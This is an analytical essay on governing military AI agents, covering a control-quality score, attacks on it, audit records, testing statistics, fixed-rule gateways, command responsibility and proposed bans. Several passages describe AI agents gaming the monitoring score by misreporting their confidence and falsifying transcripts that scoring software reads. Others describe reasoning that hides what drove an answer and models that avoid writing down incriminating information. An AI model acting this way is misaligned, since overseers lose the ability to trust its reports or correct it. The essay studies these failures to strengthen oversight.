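AMAGF requires a lot of attention from people who may have little to spare. If one commander confirms a summary from each of eight drones every 15 minutes, she has less than two minutes for each, even if she does nothing else. She must also enter her own confidence in every monitored assessment. If she changes her mind but doesn't update the figure, the software will compare the drones' beliefs with an opinion she no longer holds.

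The checkpoint schedule may itself lower the score. If the checkpoint due at minute 15 took place, the freshness figure of 0.85 at minute 23 implies a maximum of about 53 minutes between checkpoints. A drone would leave the normal level about 11 minutes after each checkpoint, roughly four minutes before the next one is due.

Time may also be the wrong way to space checkpoints, because an agent can do a lot between them. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) cites a simulation of 847 workflows in which agents' behaviour began to drift after a median of 73 interactions. An agent that called a tool every five seconds would reach that point in about six minutes. Checkpoints after a set number of actions would suit a busy agent better, though they would come more often when the commander was busiest.

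The commander's workload increases as control deteriorates. At the elevated level she handles more checkpoints and probes, and at the minimal level she must approve every action. If she falls behind and misses a checkpoint, the drones face more restrictions, which may give her more decisions to make. Hepworth and colleagues describe a similar tension in human control generally, where supervision close enough to be meaningful can take away the autonomy that made the machine useful.

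Sahoo lists operator workload among AMAGF's main limitations. He suggests studying setups where other AI systems handle routine monitoring. This would save time, but Davidovic's objection to AI monitors would apply, because the commander would depend on another system's interpretation of the agents' actions. Experiments with real operators could show how many drones one person can supervise before missed checkpoints become common.

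### Attacks on the governance layer

AMAGF also gives an enemy something new to attack. An adversary could lower the score so that a force restricts its own agents, which Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance." The adversary could feed the agents strange data, or fabricate evidence that a reliable sensor is compromised so that the commander resets true beliefs. It could also make healthy drones appear to misbehave so that the force isolates them. Jamming the radio might be easier, because a missed checkpoint is enough to limit a drone to reversible actions.

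The river scenario is a small example of such an attack. False data misled three drones, and the software restricted all eight for about five minutes. The restriction did little harm because watching a river is reversible. An air-defence agent could not fire under the same restriction, and the troops it was protecting would be exposed.

Using the minimum makes these attacks easier, because the enemy needs to lower only one of the six metrics. An average would be harder to manipulate but could hide a total failure on one metric. A compromise is to keep the minimum and choose the response according to which metric fell and what the mission needs. If jamming delayed the checkpoints, for example, an air-defence agent might keep narrow authority to shoot down incoming missiles. The commander would have to approve this before the mission, knowing she might be unable to withdraw it during the jamming.

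Sahoo proposes varying the thresholds randomly within approved ranges, keeping their values secret, and including attacks on the score in tests. The first two measures would hinder an enemy trying to hold the score just below a threshold, but would do little against jamming or false data that pushes the score close to zero. Random thresholds would also make it harder for the commander to predict when her own drones would stop. Sahoo acknowledges the problem needs more analysis.

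Dividing a budget can limit the damage from one compromised agent. In Mohammadi's simulation, a rogue group of agents used so much of a shared budget that an innocent group could do only 48% of its work. When each group had a separate cap, the innocent group could do 89%. Mohammadi warns that attackers could still reserve budget they don't intend to use, to block everyone else.

An agent could also manipulate the score. Several of AMAGF's metrics rely partly on what the agent reports about its confidence, state and interpretation of orders. In the Hugging Face attack, agents falsified parts of some transcripts because they expected scoring software to read them. An agent that learned to report lower confidence in a disputed target would keep its freedom to act without changing its plan. Metrics based on behaviour, such as where a drone points its sensors after a correction, are harder to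 fake.

Comparable civilian schemes have not solved this problem either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their controls are a potential target and that they have yet to test them against attackers. In a military system, the belief reset may need the most protection. An enemy who took over the commander's console could use the reset to erase the agents' correct beliefs and have them form new ones from sources the enemy controlled. Requiring a second officer to approve each reset would reduce this risk but slow the response to real contamination.

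## What should be recorded, tested, restricted or banned?

A live measure such as the Control Quality Score can warn a commander that control is slipping, but investigators need a record to work out afterwards why a strike hit the wrong truck. Armed forces also need test results before they field an agent, and limits that hold even when the agent misreads its orders. They may decide to ban some uses however well the agent performs in tests.

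### What a record must hold

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, define auditability as the property that lets an auditor determine what an agent did, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Ordinary logs often don't contain enough information for this. A log may record that an agent queried a database but omit the query and the answer. It may show that a person approved an email, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version. The auditor then can't distinguish a routine approval from a successful attempt to get around the policy.

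A force should write its rules for AI agents first, then design the log to record what is needed to check them. If the log doesn't record who approved each strike, no one can use it to tell whether an agent obeyed the rules requiring approval, however many entries it has.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues that harm comes from a sequence of actions, so the record has to keep them in order and show what led to what. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that developers should log the plans an agent rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. It also makes whoever runs the orchestration layer responsible for keeping records consistent when several agents work together.

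Suppose the strike on the hostage convoy goes ahead, and troops later find the hostage's body in the third truck. A full record might contain these entries:

| Record | Entry | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Order as given | "Find the truck with the hostage and clear the others" | The commander did not say how certain the agent had to be |
| Agent's reading | Clear any truck with less than a 5% chance of holding the hostage | The agent chose the 5% threshold |
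| Plan versions | The first plan had a second drone pass over every truck; the third plan skipped truck 3 | The agent dropped a check that might have revealed the hostage |
| Tool calls and permissions | The agent moved the drone to truck 5, as its permissions allowed | No rule protected the second pass |
| Sources | One of three images of truck 3 shows a patch of blue, which the agent labelled "glare" | The evidence existed 22 minutes before the strike |
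| Model version, standing instructions and memory | A model update two days earlier; a memory note about a false alarm from glare | Either could have caused the wrong label |
| Human approvals | The commander viewed the summary for 40 seconds and approved the strike | The summary she saw did not mention the blue |

Investigators would start with the approval and work backwards. The commander never saw the blue patch, so her approval doesn't explain the error. Nor does the camera, which recorded the patch. The error began when the agent labelled the patch as glare, and investigators would find two possible causes for that in the record.

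To choose between these explanations, the investigators could rerun the same model on the same images with and without the memory note, many times each because a model's output varies. If the agent chose "glare" in 80% of runs with the note and 15% without it, the note was a major cause, and the investigators would then ask who let the agent store it without review. They could test the update the same way only if someone had kept the old model.

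### Why the agent's own explanation is not enough

The record would probably also contain the agent's written reasoning, such as "blue patch consistent with sun on the windscreen". A language model generates this reasoning as text, in the same way as its answer. The reasoning can influence the answer, but it isn't a record of the computation and may leave out the factors that decided the answer.

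Experiments have shown that a model's explanation of its answer can omit what influenced it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged doing so only about 25% of the time. Newer models may be more or less candid, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating information.

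Written reasoning is still worth keeping. It can show that an agent noticed a problem and carried on, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it recognised that its target was a real company. For the glare label, the reasoning gives investigators a hypothesis to test with reruns.

### Protecting the record and letting outsiders see it

Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the record. One method computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each entry and the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry breaks every later link in the chain. A digital signature on the entries lets an outsider verify them without trusting the system that produced them. Nian and colleagues found that only two of the existing approaches they surveyed had any protection of this kind. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds,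 so delay is a poor reason to leave out these safeguards.

A force could also give each day's final hash to an outside body, such as a court or an inspector general. The hash reveals nothing about operations, but if the force later released the log, the outside body could use the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten it. This would not prove that the log was complete or that its entries were true when the system wrote them.

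Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, examined six oversight bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia. They found that the laws that give these bodies access to classified material often exclude particular ongoing operations. At most one of the six could lawfully receive a notice that its government had authorised a specific autonomous cyber weapon.

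Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify such a body within 72 hours of authorising an offensive system that can act without approval for each engagement. The body could then question the officials who reviewed the system in closed session. Officials could easily write a misleading summary, but several of them would struggle to keep a false story consistent under questioning. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no direct test of this idea. Their proposal covers cyber operations that could affect civilian infrastructure, but a legislature could apply the same procedure to targeting agents.

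Without such a duty, the public may wait a long time for an explanation. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* noted in July 2026 that the Pentagon had issued no official statement on the Minab school strike in the four and a half months since it happened.

### What did the commander know?

A record can identify who approved a strike without anyone being held responsible for it. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a Pentagon research centre in Hawaii, summarises this as "traceability is not accountability". Legal responsibility depends largely on what people knew.

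The commander who approved the strike on the convoy is responsible for her own decision, although an honest mistake about a target is not usually a war crime. Command responsibility makes her superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by people under their command.

Additional Protocol I holds superiors responsible for a subordinate's breach if they failed to take all feasible measures against it and either knew of it or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that the subordinate was committing or about to commit it. The *Rome Statute*, which established the International Criminal Court, sets a stricter standard for military commanders, who are liable if they "should have known".

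In the Blaškić case, the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that a superior is not liable for mere negligence. He must have had information available to him that put him on notice of crimes, and knowing of some risk, however low, is not enough. Malik and colleagues conclude that knowing what an autonomous system could do would not meet that test. A fast system may also give no warning before it causes harm.

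Suppose a colonel commands the unit that struck the convoy, and suppose a court treats the strike as a subordinate's crime. The likely results under the two standards differ most when nobody looked for problems:

| What the colonel had before the strike | Blaškić standard | "Should have known" standard |
|---|---|---|
| A manual stating that the agent sometimes mislabels images | Probably not enough | Arguable |
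| An unread report that the agent had dismissed a sign of a hostage last week | Possibly enough, since the report was available | Probably enough |
| No reports, because the unit had stopped checking discarded images | Probably not enough | Arguable, since proper supervision would have produced reports |

Under the Blaškić standard, a superior may face less legal risk if nobody reviews the logs. An armed force can remove this incentive by requiring regular review of discarded evidence and disciplining superiors who neglect that duty.

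The assumption that a subordinate committed a crime may not hold when an agent is involved. An agent can't form criminal intent, and if the people around it each made an innocent mistake, there was no crime for the colonel to prevent. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, propose adapting command responsibility and the rules on accessories to close this gap. Prosecutors would still need a court with jurisdiction, and the United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined the Rome Statute.

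Stricter liability could also be unfair if commanders lack the means to check AI recommendations. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes a commander who must answer for an AI recommendation within 90 seconds, although they neither built nor reviewed the system and cannot fully audit it. It notes that Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 sets out principles but no operational standard. A force that wants to hold that commander responsible should specify what they must check and give them enough time to do it.

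### How many tests are enough?

To claim with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. An agent that fails with probability p on each trial has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n trials without failing. For an agent that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 on average, that chance falls to 5% when 0.999ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3,000.

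| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is not especially low for targeting. At that rate, an agent that made 200 recommendations a day would produce a wrong one every five days on average.

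The calculation also assumes that someone can recognise every failure and that the trials resemble real missions. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) shows that such assumptions can be badly wrong. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, sorted crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023 into four types. Designers had anticipated two of these, missed objects and bad plans, which together caused 17% of the crashes. In the other 83%, cars braked, possibly for obstacles that did not exist, or responded badly to other road users' unexpected actions. She concludes that testing weapons only in simulation may never reveal such failures, because a simulation contains the problems its designers thought of.

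Her 50% figure for false obstacles is probably too high as a measure of perception errors, because it includes crashes in which another driver hit the car from behind, and these happen to human drivers too. In an earlier paper, she put false detections at only about twice the number of missed ones, which would be roughly 20%. Even so, a large share of the crashes came from problems that designers had not expected.

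A range that could stage ten realistic missions a day would need 300 days to run 3,000 physical trials. If the vendor updated the model monthly, it would release ten newer versions by the time testers finished with the first.

Memory also weakens the result. Testers usually start each trial with a clean agent, but an agent in the field may carry notes from a hundred missions. If testers let memory build up instead, one bad note could affect many later trials, so the trials would no longer be independent.

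Random trials estimate how often an agent fails by chance, but that estimate no longer holds if an enemy can cause the failure. Suppose an agent misreads any truck with a certain pattern on its tarpaulin, and one truck in 5,000 has that pattern. The agent has about a 55% chance of passing 3,000 random trials, but an enemy who discovers the flaw can paint the pattern on every truck. A force therefore also needs testers who deliberately search for ways to make an agent fail.

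For these reasons, approval should cover one exact configuration of model, instructions, tools, permissions and tested range of memory. A retest should follow when:

- any part of that configuration changes;
- the agent moves to a new region, season or enemy;
- investigators find a near miss or a successful deception;
- officers start to overrule the agent much more often than before.

To retest an agent after a change, testers could first run the old and new versions on a few hundred difficult cases, and start a full campaign of thousands of trials only if the results differ in ways that matter. A force can also reduce retesting by freezing the model and restoring a tested memory before each mission, but the agent would then learn nothing from experience.

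All this requires staff. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and Cummings reports that the US government has significantly cut its AI testing workforce.

### Limits the model cannot reinterpret

Because tests will miss some failures, a force also needs limits that work when the agent is wrong. Davidovic recommends that parts of the orchestration layer run without a language model interpreting them. Engineers can do this with a gateway, ordinary software that checks each of the agent's requests against fixed rules before passing it to a tool. Khoo, Foo and Lee, in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a civilian framework from Singapore's government technology agency, point to two languages for writing such rules, Progent and AgentSpec.

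The framework sorts safeguards into three levels: fundamental ones that every project must adopt, standard ones that a project may adapt, and best practices for high-risk systems. A military version could make the gateway a fundamental safeguard for any agent that can move a vehicle or contribute to a strike.

Three kinds of limit have different costs:

| Limit | Delay | If the radio link fails |
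|---|---|---|
| The agent has no strike command at all | A person must start every strike | People at the weapon can still fire, but an uncrewed weapon can't |
| An officer's code for each irreversible action | Seconds to minutes per action | The agent can't take the action |
| Fixed rules on place, time and number | Milliseconds | The rules still work if they run on the vehicle |

At 8.3 milliseconds each, software checks on 300 tool calls would add about 2.5 seconds to a mission. If three of those calls also needed an officer's approval, at two minutes each, the approvals would add six minutes. It therefore makes sense to save human approval for actions that nobody can undo, such as switching on a radar that an enemy will detect.

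Sometimes even one approval takes too long. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 25 kilometres in about 83 seconds, so a ship's crew could not wait two minutes for a code. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that autonomous military systems may also have to act without communications and alongside allied forces' systems.

This is another reason for an officer to grant narrow authority in advance. For example, an officer might allow a ship's defences to launch up to four interceptors, only within ten kilometres of the ship and only until 18:00. Software on the launcher would count the launches and check the time, regardless of what the agent had concluded. But if a friendly helicopter arrived unexpectedly at 17:50 while the link was down, the launcher would still be allowed to fire.

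A fixed rule also works only if the facts it uses are correct. Software can check coordinates, times and codes reliably, but it can't tell whether a person is a civilian. If a rule forbids strikes on vehicles labelled "civilian" and the agent writes the labels, the agent effectively decides when the rule applies. A ban on strikes near listed schools would not have protected the school in Minab if the list had come from the same outdated database. Rules should therefore use data that the agent can't edit and that people keep up to date.

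The gateway must also be the only way to reach the tools. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrongly believed they had cut their agents off from the internet. Nian and colleagues found 617 security problems in six prominent open-source agent projects, so a force would need to fix such software before building on it.

### The case for prohibiting generative AI in weapons

Some critics doubt that tests and limits can make language models safe enough for weapons. In the 2025 position paper *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings proposes a moratorium on generative AI that controls, directs or guides any weapon. Generative AI, which includes language models, produces text, images or other content. The moratorium would cover targeting and assistance to operators as well as firing, so it would probably apply to the truck-finding agent at headquarters, which most weapons rules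 don't cover.

Cummings argues that decisions about force require judgment under great uncertainty. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq put up a sign in English that identified a plant as a baby milk factory. The United States bombed it, claiming it was a biological weapons facility, and its purpose is still disputed. To judge such a case, a person has to consider the plant's history, whether Iraq could have converted it, and why the sign was in English. Cummings says generative AI can imitate this kind of reasoning but can't do it reliably.

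She also rejects human supervision as a remedy, because a model that often fabricates information would flood its operators with false reports, and time pressure would worsen automation bias. Generative AI has also developed much faster than earlier weapons technology. The US military worked on modern drones for 30 years before first deploying the Predator in 1995, while generative AI had no comparable period of military testing.

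Much of her evidence is out of date. She cites studies in which GPT-4 produced successful plans in only about 12% of attempts, but current models can complete software tasks that take a person a week. Her argument from unpredictability is less dated. She accepts that developers may never eliminate hallucinations (fabricated answers), but wants them to be able to predict when these are likely. Researchers still can't reliably predict which long runs will go badly wrong.

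The moratorium would end once developers could predict hallucinations and had a science of testing, with physical ranges to practise on. Cummings concedes that such systems mature only through exposure to the real world, which a ban limits. She proposes test ranges as a solution, but no range can fully reproduce an enemy who is trying to deceive the system.

Her 2026 analysis is more cautious about bans. It calls generative AI "highly unsuitable" for weapons but recommends strict governance and testing "rather than outright bans", because the same AI runs in household devices and aircraft. The two papers are compatible if the first supports a temporary ban on one technology and the second opposes a permanent ban on AI in weapons generally. But the shared technology is a weak objection to her own moratorium, because a government can prohibit one use of a technology and allow others, just as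 it can ban chlorine as a weapon and still allow it in swimming pools.

### Licensing by authority

A licensing system would let armed forces use an agent for some purposes and not others. CSIS's *Lost in Definition* proposes classifying agents by what they may do inside an organisation rather than by how advanced the model is. Officials would record where the agent is used in the workflow, what it may start without approval, whether it works with people or other agents, and who is responsible for its actions. They would also record how earlier design choices shape its output and which human routines it changes.

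CSIS proposes requiring vendors to supply a capability sheet, which would determine how their products are tested. An agent with wide authority over critical systems would face deliberate attacks and exercises with real staff, while an advisory tool would need less testing. CSIS argues that the requirement would help buyers spot simple chatbots sold as agents, as well as powerful agents described as assistants to avoid scrutiny.

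An agent's place in the workflow matters as well as its formal authority. If agents were classified only by what they may start without approval, the truck-finding agent would be in a low class, even though it chooses which images the commander sees. Testers could correct this by showing officers the evidence the agent left out and measuring how often they change their decision.

Classifying systems restricts nothing unless each class has consequences. ARI's proposal to certify systems before a contract would add some. Each system would need a standard document listing its tests, known failures and suitable uses. Weapons would operate semi-autonomously by default, and a commander would need a mission-specific reason to use one in fully autonomous mode. The licence could then lapse whenever any of the retest conditions occurred.

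### Nuclear decisions, and who could enforce a limit

A licence must also exclude some uses. The Washington think tank CNAS (2022) considers a total ban on military AI infeasible because the technology is so widely available, but thinks states could prohibit specific uses. It notes that the ban on blinding lasers has worked well so far, while attempts to restrict submarine warfare and the bombing of cities failed.

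Letting AI make nuclear launch decisions is the most widely accepted candidate for a ban. Few states have nuclear weapons, and none gains much from letting software decide to use them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) cites the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

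But a ban on agents making launch decisions could still allow them in the warning system. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. An agent that merged the satellite data with other reports into a single confident conclusion might have removed the details that made him doubt the alarm. A stronger rule would also require that the people who assess a warning can see the unprocessed data from each sensor.

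| Proposal | Who could enforce it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cummings's moratorium | Defence ministries, by refusing to buy or approve such systems, and legislatures, by denying funds | Other states can't see what software a weapon runs |
| CSIS's classification | Pentagon buyers and testers, using categories set by the US standards institute, the Pentagon's AI office and the White House budget office | Vendors fill in the sheets, and later changes in permissions can make them wrong |
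| ARI's certification | Congress, by law, and contracting officers, by withholding awards | Too few testers |
| A ban on AI in nuclear decisions | Each nuclear state's own leaders and legislature | Rivals have no agreed way to inspect one another |

Vendors can enforce limits too. Cummings recounts that soon after OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril on defences against aerial threats, it cut off a person who had connected ChatGPT to a voice-controlled gun. A company's limits therefore depend partly on who the customer is.

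### Does restraint give the enemy an advantage?

Opponents of such limits within the military argue that speed wins battles, so a force that waits for approvals will lose to one that doesn't. In its January 2026 strategy, quoted by Davidovic, the Pentagon promises AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, American representatives also argued at the United Nations in 2025 and 2026 that fixed wording on human control goes beyond existing law and could unnecessarily restrict legitimate capabilities.

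The argument is strongest for defence against missiles and drone swarms, where a slow response can get a ship's crew killed. It is weaker for fixed targets, such as the building in Minab, because a force that quickly destroys the wrong target has wasted a weapon and perhaps killed civilians. Rules could therefore allow narrow advance authority for urgent defence and require slower checks for planned strikes.

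Restraint is also less of a disadvantage if rivals accept the same limits, but each side would need a way to verify that the others comply. This is harder than counting missiles in a silo, because inspectors can't tell from the outside whether a drone waits for an officer's code, and its owner could remove that requirement with a software update after the inspectors left.
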